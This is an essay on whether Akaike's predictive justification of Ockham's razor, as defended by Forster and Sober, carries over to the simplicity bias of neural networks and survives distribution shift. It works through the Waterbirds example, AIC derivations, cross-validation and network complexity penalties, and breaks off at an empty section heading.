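# Can Akaike's predictive justification of Ockham's razor support the simplicity biases of neural networks, and does it survive distribution shift?

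## What is the question, and what do you need to know to follow it?

Ockham's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended it as a guide to prediction, arguing that simpler models deserve preference when, and because, we can expect them to predict new data more accurately. They based their argument on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how much predictive accuracy a model loses through its flexibility.

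Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, favour simple solutions too. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Engineers encourage it during training, but part of it arises on its own. If Forster and Sober are right about curves and equations, their argument may also give us a reason to trust a network's output on new data. Whether it does may depend on where the new data come from, as a set of bird photographs shows.

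### The bird photographs

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to label each bird as a water bird, such as a gull or a pelican, or as a land bird. In the training images, 95% of the water birds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the land birds appear on land backgrounds.

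A standard image network labelled every training photograph correctly. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new photographs, weighted to match the training set's mix of birds and backgrounds. Its accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would give 50%.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of a similar network on each combination. Its average was also 97.3%, but its worst score was higher, probably because they chose the training settings to do well on the worst group. The counts of training photographs in the table come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026).

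| Bird and background | Training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "water bird" whenever there is water in the picture gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs right, which is 95%. On a set where each kind of bird appears equally often over water and over land, it gets exactly half right. The real network is less crude, since its 72.6% accuracy is well above half. But its accuracy drops by more than twenty points when the background stops matching the bird, so it clearly relies heavily on the background.

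The background is also, on the face of it, the simpler thing to go by. Roder and Schweighofer note that backgrounds tend to have simple features and to fill most of the image. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a direct comparison on the bird data, with one classifier for the background and another for the bird. Both were perfect on the training photographs, but the background classifier scored 96% on test photographs and the bird classifier 88%, and the paper treats the background as the simpler feature for that reason. (There are other ways to measure simplicity in a network, and they need not agree.)

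An engineer who knows only that the network found a simple rule, and that the rule scored 97.3% on photographs kept out of training, has good reason to expect it to work on new photographs from the same source. The network cannot have memorised photographs that were not used in training, and a simple rule has little room to fit the accidents of one batch of pictures, so its success is unlikely to be a fluke. The link between water birds and water is a real regularity in that source and will appear in every new batch from it. But simplicity and a high test score don't show that the rule will work where that link fails, and it would misclassify a gull photographed in a wood.

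Roder and Schweighofer also ran a version with no mismatched birds in the training photographs, and standard training did worse, scoring 33.4% on the worst combination. A test on photographs from the same source would not have revealed this failure, because none of them would have shown a mismatched bird.

### Curves, signal and noise

Forster and Sober's argument begins with a much simpler prediction problem. *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (Sober, 2002) describes a sealed pot on a stove, with a thermometer and a pressure gauge attached. You heat the pot to various temperatures, write down the pressure each time, and plot the readings as points on a graph. The problem is to find the curve that describes the general relation between temperature and pressure.

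One candidate is the set of all straight lines, y = a + bx. Another is the set of parabolas, y = a + bx + cx². Each set is a model family, whose members share a form but differ in the values of their adjustable parameters. The lines have two parameters (a and b) and the parabolas have three (a, b and c). Fitting a family to the data means finding the member that comes closest to the points.

The readings mix signal and noise. The signal is the real relation between temperature and pressure, which will still hold the next time someone heats the pot. The noise is everything that affected these readings but will not repeat in the same way, such as a small misreading of the gauge.

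A richer family always fits the old data at least as well as a simpler family it contains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* explains that every straight line is also a parabola, one with c = 0, so the best parabola can never fit worse than the best line. With enough parameters, the fit becomes perfect. For eight readings at eight different temperatures, some polynomial with eight parameters passes through all of them. That curve usually predicts a ninth reading badly, because it bends to reach every point and some of the bends follow the noise.

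This is overfitting, which Sober describes as mistaking noise for signal. Underfitting is the opposite fault, where a family is too inflexible to capture the signal, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy pictures the trade-off as "Ockham's hill". Predictions improve up to the top of the hill as each added parameter captures more signal, then get worse as further parameters capture mostly noise.

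### Likelihood

"Fits well" needs a measure, and the usual one is likelihood. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the data. A curve on its own gives no probability to a reading that lies off it, so one has to add an assumption about the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently from one reading to the next, then the logarithm of the likelihood of a curve f, for n readings, is

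log L = −(n/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/2σ²) × Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

The sum at the end adds up the squared vertical distances between the readings and the curve. With σ fixed, a smaller sum means a higher likelihood, so the line with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest sum.

Statisticians work with log-likelihood because multiplying the probabilities of independent readings soon produces tiny numbers, whereas their logarithms can be added. Dividing the sum by the number of readings, n, gives the log-likelihood per data point. Akaike's framework measures predictive accuracy on this scale. Predictive accuracy is how well a family's best-fitting member predicts new data on average.

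A hypothesis can have a high likelihood, meaning that it makes the evidence very probable, and still be improbable itself. In Sober's example, two students in a seminar room above a lake both think that there is a boat with a red sail. Their matching thoughts are more probable if both are looking at the same object. But if there are many objects on the lake and each student picks one at random, it was improbable beforehand that they would pick the same one.

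### Training, held-out and deployment error

Training error is the error on the data used to fit the model. It makes flexible models look better than they are, for the reason just given. So people usually set aside part of the data before training, then measure the trained model's error on that part. This is called held-out error, and the model's accuracy on the same part is called held-out accuracy. Because the held-out data come from the same source as the training data and had no influence on the fit, they give a fair estimate of how the model will do on more data from that source, apart from random sampling error.

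Deployment error is a model's error in actual use. It matches held-out error, on average, only if the deployment data come from the same source as the held-out data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease found mainly in older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used blood from university students for its healthy samples. A classifier could have told the students from the people with the disease almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, because the two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Most of those differences would have disappeared among the patients tested in actual use.

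### Neural networks

A neural network is a function with adjustable weights. For a photograph, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces a probability for each label. Each architecture therefore defines a model family, with one member for each setting of the weights. The family of straight lines has two adjustable numbers, while ResNet50, the network that Sagawa and colleagues used on the birds, has more than twenty million.

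Training means looking for weights that give a low loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the log-likelihood per example with the sign reversed. A photograph adds about 0.1 to the total if its correct label gets probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if that label gets 0.01. So training a classifier is usually a search for high likelihood, as with the pot, although engineers mostly report the percentage of labels that are right.

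Gradient descent searches for weights that give a low loss. For each weight, it uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in those directions and repeats the process many thousands of times. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Each training step therefore also pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and a weight stays large only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Weight decay is one form of regularisation, which is any change to training that gives up some fit to the training data for a less complex solution. The constant is often tiny (the default for ResNet50 is 0.0001), and at standard settings like this the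 bird network still fitted every training photograph.

### Distribution shift

A distribution, here, is the pattern of how often each combination of input and label turns up. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one in deployment. Write x for the input and y for the label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts the kinds of shift by splitting the joint distribution in two ways:

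P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), how often different inputs occur, while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

**Label shift** is a change in P(y), the frequency of the labels, while P(x | y) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example from medical diagnosis, in which a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms as before.

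**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x) while the frequencies of the inputs stay the same. In the textbook's example, the name for the same soft drink varies across the United States.

Nothing can guarantee good results after a shift without some assumption about how the two distributions are related. The textbook gives the example of a world in which the animals look the same as before, but every "cat" is now labelled "dog" and every "dog" is labelled "cat". Learning to classify the old photographs well would not help, and new photographs without labels would not show that anything had changed.

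Real cases can involve more than one kind of shift. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the move from the skewed bird training set to the balanced test set as probably involving both covariate and label shift, since the backgrounds and the proportions of the two kinds of bird both change. The kind of shift also depends on which part of the input we consider. The relation between the whole photograph and the label stays the same, because a gull is a water bird wherever it stands. But for a rule that uses only the background, the move is a concept shift, because the relation between background and label changes. In the training set, 85% of the photographs with water in them show a water bird, while in the balanced set water birds are no more common over water than over land.

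### What simplicity might be a reason for

Someone may prefer a simple hypothesis because it is convenient, because they believe it is true, or because they expect it to predict accurately. Convenience is the least controversial reason. Sober mentions that a simpler theory can be more pleasing, easier to remember or easier to test. A small network also takes less compute to run, but none of these advantages bears on whether its outputs are right.

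Truth and accurate prediction are harder to keep apart, but the lines and parabolas show that they differ. Every straight line is also a parabola with c = 0, so whatever the data, the claim that the true curve is a straight line cannot be more probable than the claim that it belongs to the parabola family. Sober credits this point to Karl Popper. Yet the best-fitting line may well predict the next reading better than the best-fitting parabola, because it fits less of the noise. This can happen even when the true relation is slightly curved and the straight-line hypothesis is false.

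Forster and Sober's argument is about accurate prediction, and so is the question of whether it extends to neural networks. The question is whether the simplicity of a network's rule is a reason to expect it to label new photographs correctly. Asking this doesn't require believing that the world is simple or that the rule is true.

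## How does Akaike's theorem make simplicity a reason to expect accurate predictions?

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argued that data can support choosing a line over a parabola, even though the best parabola never fits worse than the best line. Philosophers used to hold that this choice had to rest on something other than the data, such as a background theory, prior probabilities or a preference for simplicity. Akaike's 1973 theorem makes Forster and Sober's argument possible because it estimates how accurately a family of curves will predict from only the data used to fit it.

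### Predictive accuracy

Suppose you take n readings from the pot on the stove and find the straight line with the highest likelihood. You then take n new readings from the same pot and calculate their log-likelihood per reading under the original line. Luck affects the score in any one trial, so you repeat the whole procedure many times, fitting a new line each time, and average the scores. That average is the predictive accuracy of the family of straight lines. You would find the predictive accuracy of the family of parabolas in the same way.

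The score applies to the family as a whole, because each trial fits a different line. It also depends on the number of readings, n. When n is small, the fitted line varies a lot from trial to trial and often lies far from the best line in the family, but it hardly varies when n is large.

Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, connects this average with the Kullback-Leibler discrepancy, which statisticians use to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. If g is the distribution that really produces the data, and f is the one that a fitted hypothesis gives, the discrepancy is

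∫ g(x) log g(x) dx − ∫ g(x) log f(x) dx

The first integral does not depend on f. The second is the average log-likelihood of a new data point under f. So a hypothesis that predicts new data better on average is closer to the true distribution in this sense.

Nobody can calculate predictive accuracy directly without knowing the true source. Akaike found a way to estimate it from a single data set.

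### Where the penalty comes from

The correction is easiest to see in Norton's example of a coin. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the standard deviation of the number of heads is 5, so 55 heads is a typical result. Someone who doesn't know the coin is fair, and treats the chance of heads as an adjustable parameter, will get a best-fitting value of 0.55 from that result.

| Chance of heads | Log-likelihood of the old tosses (55 heads) | Expected log-likelihood of 100 new tosses |
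|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (true) | −69.31 | −69.31 |
| 0.55 (best fit) | −68.81 | −69.82 |

The fitted value scores 0.5 higher than the true value on the old tosses, because it fits their chance variation, and 0.5 lower on new tosses, where the chance variation will be different. Its score on the old tosses therefore overstates its expected score on new ones by about 1.

Other batches will give other numbers of heads, but the average over all batches comes out the same. To see why, write θ for the parameter, θ* for its true value and θ̂ for the best-fitting value. With enough data, the log-likelihood near its peak is close to a parabola that opens downwards:

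log L(θ) ≈ log L(θ̂) − (θ − θ̂)²/(2s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of θ̂, which measures how much the best-fitting value varies from one data set to another. The same s gives the width of the peak if the family contains the true source. Substituting θ* for θ shows that the best-fitting value fits the old data better than the true value does, by (θ̂ − θ*)²/(2s²). The average of (θ̂ − θ*)² over many data sets is s², so the average advantage is s²/(2s²), or 1/2.

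The new data had no influence on θ̂. Their log-likelihood, averaged over all possible new data sets, peaks at θ* with the same curvature as before. Using θ̂ instead of θ* therefore lowers this average log-likelihood by (θ̂ − θ*)²/(2s²), which again averages 1/2.

With k parameters there are k such gains and k such losses. Norton shows this by splitting the tosses into k batches, giving each batch its own chance of heads, and adding up the results. The best fit looks better than the truth by k/2 on the old data and does worse than the truth by k/2 on new data. An estimate of how it will do on new data has to subtract both:

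estimated predictive accuracy = (1/n) × (log L(best fit) − k)

This is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. Many statisticians multiply the bracket by −2, so a lower score is better, but that doesn't change the ranking. For large data sets the estimate is unbiased, which means it is right on average, though too high for some data sets and too low for others.

Norton also uses the formula to choose between two families for the coin: one with no parameters, which fixes the chance of heads at 1/2, and one that leaves the chance adjustable. With 100 tosses, the fixed family scores better if the number of heads is anywhere from 43 to 57. The adjustable family fits slightly better with 49 heads, but the improvement is too small to outweigh the penalty for its parameter, whereas with 40 heads the improvement is large enough.

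### A line against a parabola

For curves with a known noise variance σ², the log-likelihood is a constant minus the sum of squares divided by 2σ². Multiplying log L − k by −2σ² and dropping the constant leaves

sum of squares + 2kσ²

and the family with the lowest total has the highest estimated accuracy. An extra parameter improves the total only if it reduces the sum of squares by more than 2σ². Here are some totals for a noise variance of 1, with two possible fits for the parabola:

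| Family | Parameters | Sum of squares | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 21.0 | 4 | 25.0 |
| Parabola, slightly better fit | 3 | 19.6 | 6 | 25.6 |
| Parabola, clearly better fit | 3 | 18.5 | 6 | 24.5 |

If the parabola lowers the sum of squares from the line's 21 to 19.6, the line scores better. The reduction is 1.4, and the extra parameter would lower the sum by 1 on average by fitting noise, even if the true relation were a straight line. If the parabola lowers the sum to 18.5, the reduction is 2.5 and the parabola scores better.

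The result also depends on how noisy the readings are. With a noise variance of 0.5, the parabola would need to reduce the sum by only 1, so the drop of 1.4 would be enough. Anyone who uses this formula therefore has to know or estimate the gauge's noise variance.

Now suppose the truth is a parabola with a very slight bend, so that the squared gap between it and the best straight line averages 0.01 per reading. The noise variance is still 1. On n new readings at the same temperatures, the expected sum of squares is n + 0.01n + 2 for the fitted line and n + 3 for the fitted parabola. The n comes from noise in the new readings, which no curve can predict. The 0.01n comes from leaving out the bend, and the 2 or 3 comes from estimating that many parameters from noisy data. The line predicts better with fewer than 100 readings, even though it is false, and the parabola predicts better with more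 than 100.

AIC's total penalty for a model with k parameters doesn't grow with the number of data points n, whereas the difference in fit between models does. Per data point, the penalty is k/n, which is close to zero in a large data set. Akaike's theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer simpler models mainly when the amount of data is small or moderate relative to the number of parameters.

Forster and Sober apply the same reasoning to astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, where the planets go round the Earth, each planet's path includes a component that matches the Sun's yearly motion and has to be fitted separately. Copernicus unified these components into one motion, the Earth's own orbit, and so needed fewer adjustable parameters. If the Ptolemaic system has 20 extra parameters, it gets the better score only if it makes the observations more than e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as probable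 as the Copernican system does. With 1,000 observations, it would meet this threshold by making each one about 2% more probable on average.

### What the proof assumes

Forster and Sober list three assumptions in an appendix to their paper: the true curve is the same for the old and new data, the likelihood is asymptotically normal, and the sample is large in the domain of each parameter.

The derivation assumes that the true curve stays the same when it places the peak of the new data's log-likelihood at θ*. Suppose that some gas leaks out of the pot between the two sets of readings. The peak then moves, and the fitted line's loss depends on how far, which can't be inferred from the number of parameters. A similar change occurs when a rule that labels birds by their background is applied to photographs where the backgrounds no longer match the birds. The derivation also assumes that the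 new readings come from the same range of temperatures as the old ones, and Forster later wrote about the limits on predictions outside that range.

Asymptotic normality means that, as the data accumulate, the likelihood approaches a bell curve around a single best setting of the parameters. Its logarithm is then the downward parabola used in the derivation. Some families, such as y = abx, never behave like this. Only the product of a and b matters, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same line as a = 1 and b = 6, and the likelihood has a ridge instead of a peak. The family has two parameters but produces only the lines that y = cx produces with one. A neural network multiplies weights in successive layers in much the same way.

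The assumption about sample size can fail even when the total is large, if some parameters depend on only a small part of the data. In Norton's coin example with separate batches, one batch might have only three tosses, all heads. The best-fitting chance of heads for that batch would be 1. A single tail among the new tosses would then have a probability of zero and a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so the expected loss would be far from 1/2, even if the other batches had thousands of tosses each. The bird network has thousands of weights for every training photograph, so it's far from obvious that this assumption holds there.

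### Simplicity as a by-product

Forster and Sober call simplicity an "epistemic epiphenomenon". An epiphenomenon is a by-product with no effects of its own. Suppose the parabola's sum of squares had been 19.0, making its total 25.0, the same as the line's. Forster and Sober's view implies that the line's simplicity would then be no reason to prefer it as a predictor, because the estimate already takes the number of parameters into account.

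This makes "other things being equal" in Ockham's razor ambiguous, because it could refer to fit to the old data or to estimated accuracy. If two families fit the old data equally well, the simpler one has the higher estimated accuracy, but if their estimated accuracy is already the same, simplicity gives no further reason to prefer either.

According to Velasco's review of *Ockham's Razors*, Sober's first book, in 1975, treated simplicity as a single thing that is always a virtue. By 1988 Sober thought that its meaning and value varied from problem to problem, and in 1990 he suggested that we might do without Ockham's razor altogether. *Ockham's Razors* (2015) keeps the razor as a means to other goals. Velasco points out that on this view we could still drop the razor without changing which inferences are good, but isn't sure that we really could.

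The 2015 book describes two ways simplicity can matter. One is the predictive accuracy argument. The other applies when the simpler hypothesis has the higher likelihood, as with the two students and the red sail. Biologists reason like this when they explain the hair of many mammal species by a common ancestor that had hair. Sober shows that this inference depends on the assumption that a descendant is more likely to have hair if its ancestor had hair than if it didn't.

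Steel (2016), also reviewing *Ockham's Razors*, notes that neither the likelihood argument nor the predictive accuracy argument requires the world to be simple, or simpler hypotheses to be more probable. Both do require empirical assumptions, which may be plausible in one case and not in another. Steel's main complaint is that the book deals too quickly with Kevin Kelly, who justifies the razor by how efficiently it leads to the truth. Kelly objects that both arguments rest on assumptions about probability that are hard to justify.

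Sober doubts that simplicity has one global justification. The 2002 paper raises the possibility that there is "no such thing as *the* justification of simplicity", and his encyclopedia entry *Ockham's Razor* (2026) describes a family of different uses with no single pattern. Measures of simplicity can also conflict. Some psychologists think chimpanzees form beliefs about what other individuals see, while others think they only learn to respond to behaviour. The belief hypothesis seems simpler because it gives one explanation for many experiments, but Velasco reports that on Sober's analysis it has an extra adjustable parameter, which makes it less simple. An argument for measuring simplicity by counting parameters therefore doesn't automatically support other measures.

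### Belot and cross-validation

Belot, in *Sober as a Judge*, objects that Akaike's theorem concerns what happens as the data set grows without limit, and that good behaviour in the limit is weak support for a method. Belot's example is estimating the bias of a coin. The obvious rule is to guess the proportion of heads so far. A sillier rule is to ignore every prime-numbered toss and guess the proportion of heads in the rest. Both rules are virtually certain to converge on the true bias in the long run. But only the sillier rule depends on the order of the tosses, so we can't tell from long-run success whether order matters.

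Belot then makes the same argument about AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation. To cross-validate a family, you remove one reading, fit the family to the others, and record the squared error in predicting the missing one. You do this for every reading and add up the errors. The procedure never counts parameters. Yet Mervyn Stone proved in 1977 that it is asymptotically equivalent to AIC, a result Sober cites in *Replies to Kristin Andrews's, Gordon Belot's, and Patrick Forber's reviews*. For a wide class of problems, the two methods choose the same family once the data set is large enough. Belot argues that if AIC's good performance in the limit shows that simplicity is relevant to prediction, then the equally good performance of cross-validation shows that it is irrelevant.

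The curve-fitting case shows why the two methods agree. Each reading pulls the fitted curve towards itself. When you remove the reading, the curve moves away, and the error there grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h measures the strength of the pull. For lines and parabolas the pulls add up to k, so the average over n readings is k/n. If every reading had the average pull, removing each in turn would multiply the sum of squares by 1/(1 − k/n)², which is roughly 1 + 2k/n when n is large. Since the sum of squares divided by n is roughly σ², the result is close to the sum of squares plus 2kσ², which is the AIC total. If the pot data consist of 23 readings, multiplying by 1/(1 − k/n)² gives 25.2 for the line and 25.9 and 24.5 for the two parabolas, compared with AIC totals of 25.0, 25.6 and 24.5.

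So cross-validation does penalise flexibility, although nobody has to count the parameters. This seems to me to answer half of Belot's dilemma.

 

A model family's flexibility can affect its predictive accuracy even if the method for estimating that accuracy has no term for flexibility. This fits the idea that simplicity is a by-product.

Belot's other point stands. Sober had already conceded in the 2015 book, in a passage that Belot quotes, that Akaike's result "by itself, does not suffice to justify your using AIC", because an estimate can be right on average and still be erratic. The variation is considerable. If the true relation is a straight line and the noise variance is 1, fitting a parabola instead reduces the sum of squares by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. AIC wrongly prefers the parabola when the reduction exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of data sets.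 Belot judges the relevance of simplicity "not proven". That seems too harsh on the claim that extra flexibility has a drawback for prediction, which the derivation explains, but fair to the claim that AIC is the best way to measure that drawback.

### Message length

In *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy defend what they think is a better approach, the minimum message length principle, which they credit largely to Chris Wallace. On this principle, the best theory is the one that allows the data to be sent in the shortest message overall, where the first part of the message states the theory and the second encodes the data on the assumption that the theory is true.

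With 100 coin tosses, a message that lists the results takes 100 bits. If there were 55 heads, a code designed for a 0.55 chance of heads would save less than one bit, and stating the 0.55 would take more bits than that. If there were 80 heads, a code designed for a 0.8 chance would save about 28 bits, far more than the few needed to state the parameter. So this method also penalises extra parameters, but it does so because they take bits to state.

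Dowe and colleagues say that message length works in some problems where AIC is undefined, and that it does better on small samples. They also object that AIC can be statistically inconsistent, meaning that it can fail to settle on the truth however much data there is. With a fair coin, for example, the chance that AIC favours the adjustable family stays at about 16% as the number of tosses grows. This is a fault in a method for finding the true family, but it matters much less for prediction, because the fitted chance of heads approaches 1/2 anyway. Sober mentions a related reply by Forster, that the charge of inconsistency relies on the wrong definition of predictive accuracy.

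Dowe and colleagues' most serious example is the Neyman-Scott problem. Suppose you measure each of 1,000 objects twice with the same instrument, and want to estimate both their lengths and the instrument's noise. The best fit puts each length midway between its two measurements, which makes the measurements look more accurate than they are. The estimated noise variance is about half the true value, and measuring more objects doesn't help, because each object adds a new parameter. Dowe and colleagues conclude that AIC is not a general means to predictive accuracy. Forster and Sober's proof doesn't cover this case, because there are never more than two measurements of each length, but that is a real restriction on where the proof applies.

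In 2002, before Dowe and colleagues' paper, Sober questioned description length as a measure of simplicity. The length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to state it. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before 2050 or blue afterwards. In a language with a word for grue but none for green, "all emeralds are grue" is shorter than the statement that all emeralds are green. Sober also asks why a shorter description should be more plausible. Dowe and colleagues have an answer because their method is Bayesian. It starts from prior probabilities for the hypotheses, and it gives the same result if one rewrites the parameters in another form. But then the priors need a justification. Sober finds it hard to see why a straight line should have a higher prior probability than a curve, since that would make c more likely to be exactly 0 than to have any other value. It would be like expecting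 a sharp dart dropped onto a mile-long line to land exactly at the beginning.

The two sides also differ in their goals, since Dowe and colleagues consider finding the most probable theory at least as important as prediction. They claim that their method predicts better as well. If they are right, there are better estimates of predictive accuracy than AIC, but extra parameters would still have to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding them.

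### Noise and background facts

Norton accepts the theorem but thinks that Forster and Sober drew too much from it. Akaike never assumed that nature is simple. The penalty on parameters follows from assumptions about how the data arise, and only happens to look like a reward for simplicity. Norton illustrates this by fitting curves to three points without noise, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). One line passes through all three, but so do many cubics. If you want the data to pick out a single curve, you can score each family by the number of points it hits minus its number of parameters, and require a score of at least zero. The lines score 1 and the cubics score −1. This rule penalises parameters without any principle of simplicity, and it leads to the truth only if the true curve is a line.

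In the curve-fitting case, AIC's penalty is correct even if the family does not contain the truth, so Norton's view that AIC likewise depends above all on that assumption is too strict there. In the example with the slight bend, the fitted line's expected sum of squares is n + 0.01n − 2 on the old readings and n + 0.01n + 2 on the new ones. The error from leaving out the bend, 0.01n, appears in both and cancels, so the difference is 4, which is exactly the penalty. The assumption does matter outside such cases, and Norton mentions that statisticians have worked out extra terms for when it fails.

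Norton calls the application to Copernicus an "overreach" because the reasons for preferring the Copernican system don't essentially depend on noise in the observations. Forster and Sober's calculation does, because it compares likelihoods, which require an error distribution. The calculation therefore shows how large the penalty for 20 extra parameters would be if astronomers were fitting noisy data, but it leaves open whether that penalty explains why the Copernican system was better.

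Norton is less troubled by some other objections. Scott De Vito argued in 1997 that AIC faces the same language problem that grue raises, and Forster replied that redescribing a family doesn't change how many parameters it has. One can still hide a parameter by fixing it at its best-fitting value after seeing the data, which is part of what Forster and Sober call the sub-family problem. Norton takes this as further evidence that the formula can't detect what is really simple. Norton and Sober are closer than they may seem on the need for background facts, since Sober also holds that simplicity arguments rest on empirical assumptions.

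McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, criticises philosophers who appeal to simplicity because scientists do. Science strongly supports preferring simple models where complex ones would overfit noise. But when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, McIntyre argues, the cause is usually systematic bias, which simplicity does nothing to correct. Similarly, if the thermometer in the pot on the stove always reads two degrees too high, a line and a parabola fitted to its readings will both reproduce the error, and new readings from the same thermometer won't reveal it.

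## Can Akaike's complexity penalty be computed for a neural network?

In footnote 11 of their 1994 paper, Forster and Sober say that neural networks have the same overfitting problem as curves. They refer readers to work by John Moody and by Noboru Murata and colleagues, who sought a replacement for the parameter count k in neural networks.

Counting parameters gives absurd results for modern networks. AIC adds a penalty of k/n to a classifier's average training loss, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. The bird network has more than twenty million weights and 4,795 training photographs, so its penalty is more than 4,000. A model that ignores the photographs and gives each label a probability of 1/2 has no parameters and an average loss of 0.69. AIC would rank that model above the network, which labels 97.3% of new photographs correctly. Akaike's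 theorem assumes plenty of data for every parameter, so this result doesn't refute it, but extending the argument to networks requires a different penalty.

### Moody's effective number of parameters

Moody, in *The Effective Number of Parameters* (1991), kept the form of Akaike's correction for curves and changed the number in it:

expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ² × p_eff / n

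Both errors are mean squared errors, σ² is the noise variance, and p_eff is the effective number of parameters.

If you raise one reading by 0.1 and retrain the model, and the fitted value at that point rises by 0.03, then the reading has a pull of 0.3 on its own fitted value. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these pulls over all the readings. It is 2 for an ordinary line and 3 for an ordinary parabola. Moody calculates the pulls from derivatives, without retraining the model. The same pulls make cross-validation agree with AIC.

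With weight decay they add up to less. Take a linear model with four weights. By rotating the axes, one can describe the inputs by four directions that don't interact. Each direction has a singular value s, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it. If z is what the data suggest for one direction and λ is the weight-decay penalty, training chooses the weight w that minimises

(z − sw)² + λw²

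The solution is w = sz/(s² + λ), so the fitted value, sw, is z multiplied by s²/(s² + λ). That fraction is the direction's contribution to the effective number of parameters.

| Squared singular value | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Effective number | 4 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

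With a penalty of 1, the four-weight model overfits about as much as a model with two and a half weights. It fits the data almost fully in the direction where the inputs vary most, and hardly at all in the direction where they vary least.

Forster and Sober treat simplicity as a property of a family of curves, so the family of straight lines has two parameters however one fits them. In the table, the family stays the same while the effective number of parameters falls from 4 to 1.51. The effective number depends on the penalty and on how the training inputs are spread out. So the quantity that corrects for overfitting is the flexibility of a fitting procedure on a particular data set, which only sometimes equals the number of parameters in the family.

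Moody also tested the formula on a small nonlinear problem, with 50 data points drawn from a sum of three S-shaped curves plus noise and a model of the same form. Using ten training sets, Moody calculated the effective number of parameters that would explain the actual gap between training and test error. The full formula matched this number to within experimental error. A shortcut that treats the network as linear, as in the table, matched it only when the penalty was very large.

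In Moody's derivation, the new readings are taken at the same inputs as the old ones, and only the noise differs.

### Takeuchi's criterion and the network information criterion

Except in special cases, AIC's penalty of k assumes that the family contains the true source. Kei Takeuchi removed that assumption in 1976. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994) derived the same kind of correction for neural networks in *Network Information Criterion*, and allowed for other loss functions and regularisation.

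Their penalty uses two matrices, each with a row and a column for every weight. The curvature matrix, H, contains the average second derivatives of the loss and describes how quickly the average loss rises as the weights move away from their best setting. The noise matrix, C, contains the products of each example's first derivatives, averaged over the examples. It describes how much the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the loss varies between examples.

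With a single weight, H and C are just numbers. At the best setting, the slopes for single examples average zero over the true source, with variance C. In a sample of n examples the average slope is typically off by √(C/n), which moves the bottom of the training loss by √(C/n)/H. Moving the weight by a distance d raises the expected loss by Hd²/2, so the average cost on new data is C/(2nH). On the old data the fitted weight looks better than the best one by the same amount. The total correction is C/(nH), and with many weights it becomes

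penalty = (1/n) × trace(H⁻¹C)

where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If the loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed and the family contains the truth, then C equals H, the trace equals k, and the result is AIC.

The two can easily differ. Suppose someone fits a line to the pressure readings, assuming that the gauge's noise variance is 1 when it is really 2. C is then twice H, and the trace is 4. AIC would subtract 2, half of what it should.

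Murata and colleagues warn that their criterion, like AIC, works only for comparing nested models, where one contains the other. A model's training loss varies by chance from one training sample to another by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, while the penalty is of order 1/n. For 10,000 examples, these orders are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the chance variation could easily be much larger than the penalty. This variation is nearly the same for nested models, so it cancels when one compares them. One can therefore use the criterion to decide whether to add hidden units to a network, but not to choose between two unrelated designs.

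They also report an objection from Hagiwara and colleagues, who pointed out in 1993 that a network can have settings where H has no inverse, so the penalty can't be calculated. Murata and colleagues replied that they expected the formula to hold as a limit when the weights approach such a setting, but they gave no proof.

### Networks without a single best setting

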